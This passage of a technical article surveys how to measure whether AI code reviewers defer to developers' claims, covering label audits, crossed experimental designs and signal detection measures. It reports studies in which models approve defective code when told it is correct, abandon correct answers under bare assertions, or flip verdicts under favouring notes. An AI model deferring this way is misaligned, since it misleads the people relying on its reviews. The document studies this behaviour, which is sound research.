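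SWE-ABS works in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for tests that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. Next, a program traces which lines of code affect the patched lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has yet run.

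The second stage uses the deliberately wrong patches, up to two per task. Besides voting on whether each patch is equivalent to the reference patch, the three models vote on whether it concerns the issue at all, and SWE-ABS drops it if the majority says no. SWE-ABS then compares the vote on equivalence with the test results:

| Majority vote | Result on the new tests | What SWE-ABS does |
|---|---|---|
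| Equivalent | Fails | Loosens the tests that rejected it |
| Different | Passes | Tries to write a test that the reference patch passes and this patch fails |
| Equivalent | Passes | Nothing |
| Different | Fails | Nothing |

The model gets three attempts at each new test. If an attempt succeeds, a failed test supports the vote. If none succeeds, the label "different" depends on the vote alone, and a tester building matched pairs should discard the patch.

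Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading AI agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 per cent. The model's first tests caught at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tracing the affected lines to make the tests run more of the code raised this to 198. Using the deliberately wrong patches to try to get past the tests raised it to 251, a much larger gain.

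Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required some peculiarity of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Otherwise, some correct patches would have counted as defective.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise SWE-ABS because it writes its tests before seeing the agents' patches and because those tests may copy details of the reference patch. In their own system, an AI agent studies each patch and writes tests based on the task description, keeping only those that the reference solution passes. A second agent then checks any failure against the task description, without using the reference solution to infer what the task requires. The system rejected 1,545 (34.4 per cent) of 4,487 patches that had passed their benchmarks'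 tests.

The system uses a second agent because a patch can differ from the reference solution without being defective. Yao and colleagues cite PatchDiff, an earlier method that looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference. Its developers could confirm only 28.6 per cent of the differing patches they reviewed as wrong, and could not decide about most of the rest. Yao and colleagues still assume that the reference solution does everything the task requires. If the reference and the patch share a defect, their system will discard the test that would have exposed it.

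### Programs that were only supposed to be correct

Some reference solutions contain defects, and a reviewer that correctly reports one can be marked wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a written requirement and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used 737 pairs of correct and buggy programs from HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs, which are collections of short exercises. They asked only for a verdict in one version of the prompt, and in another they also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code.

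The models rejected an average of 41.9 per cent of the code that the collections labelled correct when Jin and Chen asked only for a verdict, and 60.7 per cent when they also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen concluded that models are biased towards finding fault and that more elaborate prompts make this bias worse.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models from six companies, among them GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Before the main run, he audited the labels. The MBPP tests that Jin and Chen had released turned out never to run. For the shipment function, tests with the same fault would look like this:

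```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([1]) == 4
    assert candidate([25, 3]) is None
```

This code defines `check` but never calls it with a final line such as `check(shipment_price)`, so Python evaluates neither assertion and any program that loads will pass. All 533 supposedly correct MBPP programs had passed this way, and so had 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the buggy ones did.

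He also found that the 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different requirements, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times. Of the 528 distinct buggy MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of faulty indentation, which reviewers were told to ignore in the prompt. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them were identical to a correct program, making them in effect equivalent mutants. If a reviewer followed the instructions and accepted these programs, each acceptance would have been counted as false.

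Farrag then ran the programs against the strongest public tests he could find and excluded those whose labels disagreed with the results. He also added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. The audited set had 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. The false rejection rate on this set was 10.6 per cent for a verdict alone and 16.0 per cent for a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

Many of the remaining "correct" programs were wrong. Part of the evidence came from comparing the reviewers' fixes with the original Python programs. Farrag ran both on the same generated inputs, and in 64 cases their outputs differed on an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the reviewer's fix in 57 of these cases and the supposedly correct program in 2.

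He replayed such inputs, including on the Java versions, and found 36 defective programs. He then examined every program that at least one reviewer had rejected when asked to explain and fix, and found 39 more. Further checks added 4, so 79 of the 424 programs, or 19 per cent, failed on valid inputs after passing the audit. One was meant to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the Java programs failed on very large integers or negative remainders.

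Reviewers had already named the defect when rejecting 29 of the 39 programs that the review of rejections exposed. After Farrag removed the 79 programs and restored a few that faulty tests had excluded, false rejection fell to 3.7 per cent when reviewers gave only a verdict and 5.9 per cent when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
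| Jin and Chen's five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after removing the 79 programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The labels cannot explain the largest drop in the table, between the first two rows, because both rows use the same labels. The models, their settings and the date all changed between the two studies, and Farrag cannot say how much each contributed. Better labels account for much of the remaining decline, although the audited set also includes the Java programs. With the final labels, asking for an explanation and a fix still raised false rejection by 2.2 percentage points.

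The final rates also depend on how strictly one reads the requirement. In 29 of the 79 programs, the only defect appears at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer that Java can store. If these programs count as correct, the rates become 5.0 and 8.7 per cent.

Farrag's figures also show that the reviewers approved programs with unplanted defects far more often than programs labelled buggy. When he asked for explanations and fixes, the reviewers proposed 406 fixes to programs in the audited correct set, about 285 of them for the 79 defective programs. The six reviewers gave 474 verdicts on those 79 programs, so they rejected them about 60 per cent of the time and approved them about 40 per cent. They approved only 0.8 per cent of the programs labelled buggy. If Farrag had relabelled the 79 programs as defective instead of dropping them, the false acceptance rate would have been about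 5 per cent.

### What a wrong label costs

A few false labels can distort a reviewer's score badly. Suppose that a share *e* of the programs labelled defective are really equivalent to the correct version. The reviewer accepts truly defective programs at a rate *m*, which is its true false acceptance rate, and correct programs at a rate *a*. If it treats the equivalent mutants like other correct code, the tester will observe:

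observed acceptance = (1 − e) × m + e × a

Suppose a reviewer accepts 2 per cent of defective programs and 90 per cent of correct ones, and 5 per cent of the programs labelled defective are actually correct. That share is realistic, since Farrag's 28 mislabelled programs were 5.3 per cent of the buggy MBPP set. The reviewer would appear to accept 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 90 = 6.4 per cent of defective programs, more than three times the true rate, and about 70 per cent of its apparent mistakes would be correct verdicts.

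The same labels do little harm to a poor reviewer's score:

| True false acceptance | Observed rate | Observed / true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.0% | 10 |
| 2% | 6.4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 42.5% | 1.1 |

Label errors therefore matter most for the best reviewers, and can even reverse a ranking. A reviewer that accepts 1 per cent of defective programs and 98 per cent of correct ones would have an observed rate of 5.9 per cent. A reviewer that accepts 2 per cent of defective programs and 70 per cent of correct ones is worse on both counts, but its observed rate would be 5.4 per cent, because it wrongly rejects more of the mislabelled programs.

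Deference is measured as the difference in acceptance with and without an assurance, so part of the error from false labels cancels. Suppose that 5 per cent of the programs labelled defective are actually correct, and that an assurance raises a reviewer's acceptance of defective programs from 2 to 10 per cent but leaves its acceptance of correct programs at 90 per cent. The observed rate of false acceptance rises from 6.4 to 14.0 per cent. This increase of 7.6 percentage points is close to the true 8, but the ratio is far off, because false acceptance appears to roughly double when it actually rises fivefold.

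The cancellation is less complete if the assurance also affects how the reviewer treats correct code. If it raised acceptance of correct programs from 70 to 95 per cent and had no effect on truly defective ones, the tester would still observe an increase of 1.25 points. None of that increase would be deference to a false claim, because the assurance would be true of every program that contributed to it.

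### A checking procedure

The order of the checks matters, because a test that never runs or a faulty original will undermine everything that follows.

1. Confirm that the tests run. Give them a program that is obviously wrong, such as one that always returns nothing, and make sure that it fails. Investigate crashes and timeouts separately, since the fault may lie in the testing equipment, as it did with six simulator artifacts in *RTLReviewBench*.
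2. Check the original against the specification before planting anything. Use tests from more than one source, and include empty inputs, negative numbers and numeric limits wherever the specification allows them. If the specification is ambiguous, clarify it or drop the program.
3. Remove duplicates, so that one program does not count several times. After planting the defect, strip comments and formatting from both versions, compare their compiled code if the language permits, and discard any pair that turns out to be identical.
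4. Find an input on which the original and the altered version differ. Run both several times, to rule out a chance failure.
5. Work out from the specification alone what the output should be for that input. Keep the pair only if the original is right and the altered version is wrong, and store the input with the label so that others can repeat the check.
6. If the correct version contains a harmless edit, search it just as hard for an input that breaks it. Ask a capable model, and a person if possible, to look for one as well. Failing to find one does not prove that the edit is harmless, so the simplest edits are the safest.
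7. Fix the labels before the reviewers under study see the programs.

Reviewers may still expose wrong labels later, as they did for Farrag. Rechecking only the programs on which a reviewer disagreed with the label favours the reviewer. Suppose 100 programs are labelled "correct", but 18 of them contain an unnoticed defect. A reviewer rejects 16 programs, 10 of them defective. A tester who rechecks only those 16 will correct 10 labels and conclude that the reviewer caught every hidden defect, when it actually missed 8 of the 18. The false rejection rate will also look slightly too low, at 6 out of 90 instead of 6 out of 82. Farrag's search also concentrated on rejected programs, so he keeps the audited labels for his main analysis and treats the lower rates as a secondary one.

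In a deference study, rechecking only the programs on which the reviewer and the label disagree would also hide part of the effect. If a developer's assurance persuades the reviewer to approve a program with an unnoticed defect, the verdict matches the false label "correct", and nobody rechecks the program. The tester should therefore recheck every program, or at least a random sample of those on which the reviewer and the label agree. The people who recheck the programs should not know what the reviewer decided or which claim it was shown.

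## Separating deference from plain error

With reliable labels, a tester can count a reviewer's mistakes. To find out how many of those mistakes a claim caused, the tester gives the reviewer both programs in every matched pair under three conditions: with no claim, with the claim "this is correct" and with the claim "this is broken". Because this *crossed* design tests every program under every condition, differences between conditions cannot come from differences between programs.

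### Six cells

| | No claim | "This is correct" | "This is broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct version | How often the reviewer rejects good code unprompted | Whether a true assurance removes some of those rejections | Whether a false accusation makes it reject good code |
| Defective version | How often it misses the bug unprompted | Whether a false assurance makes it approve bad code | Whether a true accusation makes it reject more bad code |

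Every verdict needs a fresh session, because a reviewer that has just seen the correct twin could find the defect by comparing the two versions, and one that sees its own earlier verdict may repeat it.

The cells without a claim matter because a model can favor one answer even when nobody has made a claim. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* had eight language models make 4,800 judgments about whether statements were true. Several advanced models, including GPT-4.1, did well on true statements and poorly on false ones. The paper calls this a sycophantic tendency, but it could equally be a habit of saying yes. It would count as deference only if the pattern changed when somebody made a claim.

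The correct twins make it possible to identify a reviewer that rejects everything, because it rejects them too. If the test used only defective code with praise and counted approvals, that reviewer would get a perfect score. Adding a neutral condition for the defective programs would not help, since the reviewer rejects them with or without the praise.

Training can push a real model in this direction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. They also measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with the relevant facts. The training made Llama-3.1-8B give up correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often on one fact-checking dataset, but also made it correct wrong answers about 50 points less often. A test in which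 every user claim was false would have shown only the improvement.

Averaging accuracy over users' true and false claims can also hide deference. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes a study of five models that helped simulated students check their work. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. Average accuracy across the two cases would hardly have changed, even though the models were following the students in both.

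*Don't Blame The Preferences (2026)* calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure *regressive*. It calls the opposite change *progressive* and describes it as not clearly an error. In code review, a progressive change occurs when a true assurance makes the reviewer drop a mistaken objection. The verdict improves, but the reviewer may not have read the code any better than before. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures *selectivity*, meaning whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. In tests of seven AI assistants, willingness to change an answer did not by itself imply selectivity.

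### Measuring the change

The simplest measures subtract one rate from another:

shift in false acceptance = false acceptance rate with the claim − false acceptance rate in the neutral condition

shift in false rejection = false rejection rate with the claim − false rejection rate in the neutral condition

A reviewer that defers to "this is correct" will show a rise in false acceptance, usually along with a fall in false rejection. Deferring to "this is broken" has the opposite effect. The *flip rate* counts individual programs instead:

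flip rate = programs whose verdict differs between the two conditions / all programs

The flip rate includes changes in both directions, whereas a shift gives only the balance between them.

None of these measures separates a reviewer's ability to tell good code from bad from its general readiness to approve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which models decide whether to call a software tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, often needlessly.

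*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two. In this model, every program looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Correct programs vary around a low average and defective ones around a higher average, giving two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer rejects any program that looks more suspicious than some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d′*, which measures how well the reviewer can tell the twins apart. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is *c*. A positive *c* means that the reviewer leans towards approval, and a negative *c* towards rejection.

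Let H be the share of defective programs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct programs that it rejects. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models (2026)* uses the reverse calculation for a memory test, and it works for code review too:

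H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. A tester can use these formulas to calculate the verdicts to expect if a claim changed only the reviewer's leaning.

Dong and colleagues warn that c depends on the mix of examples in a test, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. A crossed design avoids this problem by comparing c across conditions on the same programs.

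### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 matched pairs and gives these verdicts:

| | No claim | "I checked it, it is correct" | "This is broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective programs rejected | 90 | 72 | 96 |
| Correct programs rejected | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| c | 0 | 0.49 | −0.54 |

The developer's assurance raises false acceptance from 10 to 28 per cent and lowers false rejection by 4 points, so accuracy over all 200 programs falls from 90 to 83 per cent. The accusation mostly harms judgments of the correct programs, where false rejection rises by 15 points.

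The assurance mostly changes the reviewer's leaning. If c had risen to 0.49 while d′ stayed at 2.56, the reviewer would have caught 79 bugs and rejected 4 correct programs. The change in leaning therefore accounts for about 11 of the 18 extra missed bugs, and the lower d′ accounts for the other 7.

Chance could explain the fall in d′. If the verdicts in the two conditions were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about −0.2 to 1.1 for the fall in d′ and from about 0.15 to 0.8 for the rise in c, so only the first includes zero. The reviewer judges the same programs twice, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, but 100 pairs are still few for detecting a modest change in d′.

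The two measures also cannot show how the claim affected the reviewer. A reviewer that copied the developer's opinion on one program in five, and judged the rest as before, would catch 72 bugs and reject 8 correct programs. That is very close to the result in the table, though this reviewer never changed its threshold. Copying the developer's opinion and changing the threshold are both forms of deference, but they might call for different remedies.

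The flip rate can differ from the shift. Suppose the assurance leads the reviewer to approve 20 of the 90 defective programs it had rejected, and to reject 2 of the 10 it had approved. The flip rate for defective programs is 22 per cent (20 of 90), while the shift is 18 points (a net 18 of 100). The two programs that flipped against the claim suggest that some of the other 20 flips may also have been accidental.

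### Verdicts that change without a claim

Some flips happen without any claim, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If a reviewer rejects a program 80 per cent of the time, two neutral runs will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of cases. A flip rate is therefore uninformative until the tester compares it with how often two neutral runs disagree.

Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, correct for accidental changes in a model's answers to multiple-choice medical questions. They tell the model that a particular wrong option is right, then count how often it switches to a different wrong option. These switches are probably accidents, since nobody suggested those options, and their number indicates how many switches to the suggested option were accidents too. This method doesn't work for code review when the only verdicts are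 "approve" and "reject", because every change from a correct verdict is to the one that the false claim supports. The tester has to estimate accidental changes by repeating the neutral condition instead.

*Greedy decoding*, in which the model always chooses its most probable answer, makes the verdicts more repeatable but can hide deference. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model defers on 20 per cent of attempts, its most probable response is still to keep its answer, so greedy decoding would show no effect. They collected 20 answers to each question under each condition and used the proportion that changed. For code review, the same approach gives each program one approval rate with the claim and another without it.

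### Setting aside what the reviewer cannot see

Bugs that a reviewer misses in the neutral condition cannot be used to measure deference to praise, and excluding them can change a result greatly. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36 per cent of a set of contradictory maths problems, but on 70 per cent of those left after the researchers excluded problems beyond its competence. For the rate to rise that much, they must have excluded at least 48 per cent of the problems.

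Excluding problems that the model cannot solve lowers the measured rate of deference in *BrokenMath*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026). The paper altered competition problems so that they asked for a proof of a false statement, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the altered versions. GPT-5 tried to prove 28.5 per cent of the 501 false statements. Among the problems that called for a full proof, the rate was 20.8 per cent when GPT-5 could solve the original version and 47.2 per cent when it could not.

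Whether inability raises or lowers measured deference depends on how a benchmark counts failures. BrokenMath counts a model as sycophantic if it overlooks the flaw in a problem and "proves" the statement, so inability inflates the score. In the Yes-Bias test, most failures of competence must have counted as something else, because removing them raised the rate. A correction for inability therefore can't assume that it always biases the result in the same direction.

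Scoring only the bugs that a reviewer caught in the neutral condition introduces *regression to the mean*. Suppose a reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of catching each of 100 bugs on any run. It catches about 70 the first time. If the tester runs those 70 again without any claim, the reviewer will catch only about 49, because some of the first catches were lucky. It appears to have changed its judgment on 30 per cent of them, although nobody has tried to influence it.

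A second neutral run removes this error. The tester uses the first run only to choose the bugs, then compares the claim condition with the second run. If the reviewer catches 49 of the 70 bugs in the second neutral run and 42 when the developer vouches for the code, the claim accounts for a drop of 10 percentage points. Comparing 42 with the original 70 would give a drop of 40 points. Greedy decoding does not fully solve the problem, because any added sentence can change a borderline verdict.

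Testers can also choose bugs by separately asking the reviewer a question that checks whether it understands the code, much as Petrov and colleagues used the original maths problems. For example, they could ask what the altered `shipment_price` function does with an empty shipment. If the reviewer correctly predicts a crash but approves the program when the developer vouches for it, it was able to follow the code. The question must come in a separate session because it points to the input that exposes the bug.

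### When a claim deserves some weight

Deferring to a developer who is usually right can make a reviewer more accurate, so a tester also needs to know how large a change in the verdicts would be reasonable. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition by Atwell and colleagues that provides a standard for this: a model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves further towards a user's position than a rational agent would on the same evidence.

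In the signal detection model, the reasonable change has a simple formula. Suppose a developer's verdicts are right a share r of the time, equally often for correct and defective programs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

rational change in c = ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The change is positive for "this is correct" and negative for "this is broken". A rational reviewer with a d′ of 2.56 and no initial leaning would respond to "this is correct" as follows:

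| How often the developer is right | c | Defective programs rejected, of 100 | Correct programs rejected, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 77 | 3 |
| 95% | 1.15 | 55 | 1 |

When the developer is right 80 per cent of the time, this reviewer misses more of the bugs that the developer vouches for, but such bugs are uncommon. If half of all programs are defective, its overall accuracy rises from 90 to about 93 per cent. A reviewer that can read the code well should change its leaning less, because the formula gives a smaller change when d′ is larger.

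In the worked example, c rose by 0.49, as if the reviewer took the developer to be right about 78 per cent of the time. In a crossed design, the same assurance accompanies both twins, so it is right half the time and deserves no weight. But the reviewer does not know this, and 78 per cent might be a sensible guess at how often developers are right in general.

The tester can remove this ambiguity by varying the developer's reliability between blocks of programs and telling the reviewer the true figure for each. In one block the developer's claims are right half the time, and in another they are right 80 per cent of the time. A rational reviewer should ignore the claims in the first block and, in the second, shift its judgment by about the amount in the table. A reviewer that gives the claims equal weight in both blocks is responding to them regardless of how reliable they are.

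Models do not necessarily weigh the information they are given correctly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts came from each. Before they were trained to be assistants, the models adjusted their answers to this share less than an ideal judge would, while most of the trained versions adjusted too much. A stated share is different from somebody's opinion of one text, but a deference study needs the same comparison with an ideal judge.

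Models can also give too little weight to what a user says. Ma and colleagues gave models the same factual note either as a reference or as the user's opinion. All four models corrected fewer wrong answers when the note was presented as the user's opinion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average correction rate fell from 60.7 to 53.9 per cent. A reviewer that ignores what every developer says has the same fault, but it would score well in a study that counts only bad approvals.

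### Easy bugs and false labels

The same change in leaning affects easy and hard bugs very differently. The table shows what happens to four kinds of bug if c rises by 0.49 and nothing else changes.

| Bugs caught with no claim | Bugs caught with the claim | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 79% | 11 |
| 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 |

A study of glaring bugs would find almost no deference in this reviewer, and a study of moderately hard ones would find a lot. Two reviewers are therefore hard to compare if one finds nearly all the bugs easy. The best bugs for measuring deference are those a reviewer catches on perhaps 50 to 90 per cent of neutral runs. The tester should choose them in a pilot and measure their neutral rates again in the main study, to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

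Perfect scores are another problem because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction (2026)*, a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the number of trials. A reviewer that catches all 100 bugs then scores 100.5/101 instead of 1. If it also approves all 100 correct programs, its d′ is 5.2. With 1,000 pairs and the same perfect verdicts, d′ would be 6.6, so when scores are perfect, d′ mostly reflects the size of the test.

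Equivalent mutants also reduce the shift slightly. If they made up 5 per cent of the supposedly defective programs, the 18-point shift in the worked example would shrink to about 17 points.

### How the claim reaches the reviewer

Small differences in wording can distort the comparison between conditions. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answers to maths and medical questions. SycEval reported more sycophancy when objections came before the model's answer than when they came after it, but the early objections always named an alternative answer and the weaker late ones did not.

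When Gupta and colleagues added an alternative answer to the late objections, models adopted the user's answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often in the five main comparisons. When the earlier and late objections both named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of those comparisons. Moving an instruction about answer format made one small model give in 19 points more often and another about 8 points less often on the same questions.

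In code review, the notes "this is correct" and "this is broken" should be equally long, confident and specific. A note like "the weight limit is broken" would also give the reviewer a hint about where to look. The neutral condition should include a note too, such as "I worked on this on Tuesday", so that any effect of having a note cancels out. Gupta and colleagues used a filler sentence for the same reason.

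The tester must also decide when the claim appears. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how models respond to a counterargument in two settings. Either a user raised it as a follow-up to the model's answer, or the model saw both answers side by side and chose the better one. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned a correct answer 80 per cent of the time in the follow-up and 43 per cent in the side-by-side comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5 and 13.4 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, abandoning correct answers more often in the side-by-side comparison.

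The side-by-side results show that much of the apparent deference came from the argument, which persuaded models even when it wasn't attributed to a user. A claim in a deference study should therefore contain no argument. A bare assertion is strong enough. When the user wrote only that the answer should be a particular option, the eight models abandoned an average of 76 per cent of their correct answers. In code review, the developer's note normally arrives with the code. An objection raised after the review measures something slightly different, because the reviewer must also reverse a verdict it has already given.

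The question needs to be worded as carefully as the claim. Petrov and colleagues checked their results by asking Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the opposite of each false statement. It tried 97.7 per cent of the time, although it had also tried to prove 55.5 per cent of the false statements themselves when asked. They conclude that the user's instruction largely determines what the model does. But they told the model what to prove in both prompts and did not ask in either whether the statement was true, so the check lacks a neutral condition. A study of code judgment can use the question "Does this program meet the specification?" in every condition and put the claim only in the developer's note.

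A model can be biased towards one answer even when the question is neutral. Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions so that "no" meant the tool was worth using, and found that four of the 16 models tested had seemed reluctant to use tools largely because they were biased towards answering "no". A tester can check for this bias in code review by asking in half the trials whether the program meets the specification, and in the other half whether it contains a defect.

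Approval and rejection are also rather coarse. BrokenMath sorts responses into four kinds of behaviour, which carry over to code review:

| Behaviour | In BrokenMath | In code review |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Disproves the false statement and recovers the original | Rejects the program, identifies the planted defect and gives a correct fix |
| Corrected | Recovers the original without disproving the false statement | Supplies corrected code without saying that the program was wrong |
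| Detected | Recognises the statement as false but does not recover the original | Rejects the program but cannot repair it |
| Sycophant | "Proves" the false statement | Approves the defective program |

These categories would reveal a reviewer that fixes a bug without mentioning it to avoid contradicting the developer. The tester should also check whether the reasons for a rejection match the planted defect. A reviewer told "this is broken" may reject a defective program for a fault it doesn't have, and a simple count would record that as a bug caught.

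A general sycophancy benchmark cannot replace these measurements. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 sycophancy papers and found that two prominent benchmarks rank the same models in opposite orders. SycEval rates Google's Gemini the most sycophantic, while ELEPHANT, which tests whether models flatter and validate people who ask for personal advice, rates it the least. *PARROT (2025)* notes similar disagreement within a single benchmark, Syco-bench, whose tests correlate weakly with one another (below 0.3). Ye and colleagues explain that the rankings reverse because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, and a model trained to resist factual objections may still flatter its users. SycEval's factual challenges are closer to a developer's false assurance, but they concern maths and medicine rather than code.

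## Experiments in which someone vouches for the code or blames it

AI reviewers approve more defective code when someone assures them it is correct, and coding agents often damage correct work when someone blames that work for a fault. Several experiments published in 2026 measured these effects. They differ in whether the model could change the work or only give a verdict, in who made the claim, and in how the researchers knew whether the code was right.

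### Comments that vouch for a program

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a single comment can change a language model's verdict on a program. For each of five programming languages, the researchers chose 200 beginners' problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Each problem had one submission that solved it and one that gave wrong answers, so the defects are natural and the labels come from the contest's results. The researchers deleted all existing comments, then asked eight language models whether each program did what the task required, with and without a new comment at the top.

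The comment "correct code" made GPT-4o approve 49.0 per cent of the incorrect Python programs, up from 36.9 per cent, and 92.2 per cent of the correct ones, up from 84.7 per cent. In signal detection terms, its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones hardly changed (d′ was 1.36 without the comment and 1.44 with it), but its bias towards approving programs doubled (c rose from 0.34 to 0.70). The share of incorrect programs it approved also rose by 9 to 12 percentage points in C++, Java and JavaScript.

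Comments about the author had smaller effects. Crediting an expert raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 1 to 4 points in these four languages. One program was meant to count the prime numbers up to 300 but printed 0, because it checked whether each number was divisible by 1 and so ruled them all out. A judge rejected this program at first, but approved it when a comment credited a code expert. When a comment credited a beginner, GPT-4o rejected 4 to 8 points more of the incorrect programs, but also 4 to 6 points more of the correct ones.

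Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's false rejection rate by 22 to 27 points and lowering its false acceptance rate by 15 to 19. Such comments aren't about whether the code is correct, but the result shows that an outdated comment left beside a planted defect could strongly affect a verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), which compares 26 AI judges of code, likewise found all of them sensitive to misleading comments, as well as to variable names and answer order.

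These judges were older models, and many of the bugs were hard for them. GPT-4o missed more than a third of the incorrect programs even without a comment. When a reviewer is that unsure, a small shift toward accepting or rejecting code changes many of its verdicts.

### Choosing between two programs

A judge choosing the better of two programs can also follow a claim instead of the code. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used 5,352 pairs of answers from *CodeJudgeBench*, each with a good answer and a bad one. The tasks were to write a program, repair one or write a test for one. For the first two tasks, the good answer passed a set of tests and the bad one failed.

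The researchers kept both answers fixed and added a note to the judge's instructions. The note always favoured the first answer, for example by calling it a refined revision and the other an unrefined draft. They ran every pair in both orders, so the note favoured the good answer in half the runs and the bad one in the other half.

| Judge and task | Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is right | Accuracy when the second is right | Average |
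|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing code | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| | Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% |
| | Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| | Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, repairing code | None | 74.4% | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| | Refined revision | 84.0% | 67.5% | 75.8% |

The notes hardly changed average accuracy, because they helped when the answers were in one order about as much as they hurt in the other. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did little better than guessing, so there was almost no judgment for a note to override. When a note described the first answer's tone as confident, the model chose that answer about 92 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B could do its task fairly well, and the notes changed its choices less.

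The effect was also larger on harder pairs. On easy repair problems, the "refined revision" note changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 2 or 3 points in either order. On hard ones, the note raised accuracy from 43.0 to 61.6 per cent when the favoured answer was right and lowered it from 54.5 to 36.7 per cent when that answer was wrong.

A tester can't assume that a judge will follow every favourable remark, because some of the notes had the opposite effect. When a note described the first answer as extended and highly detailed, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose that answer less often. On code-writing pairs where the first answer was right, its accuracy fell from 61.0 to 30.4 per cent. A note that 90 per cent of developers preferred the first answer's style also made Qwen3-4B less accurate on these pairs.

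Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but to save money they reported only the runs in which the note favoured the right answer. The model's accuracy at judging new code rose from 80.0 to 89.2 per cent when the note called that answer a refined revision. Simply following the note would also raise accuracy, so without results from runs in which the note favoured the wrong answer, this doesn't show whether the model judged the code any better.

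Qwen3-4B gave its verdict in the required format for only about 44 per cent of inputs. Its reported accuracy is often well above that, so the calculation must leave out the unusable answers. The notes may have changed which pairs the model answered usably as well as how it judged them.

### Telling a model that the code is clean

A claim can also come with an instruction to agree. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) studies *code smells*, which are signs of poor design in code that may work correctly. Examples are an overlong method and "feature envy", where a method relies too heavily on another class. Tests can't determine whether a method is too long, so the labels are human opinions, and a model whose answer differs from a label isn't necessarily wrong.

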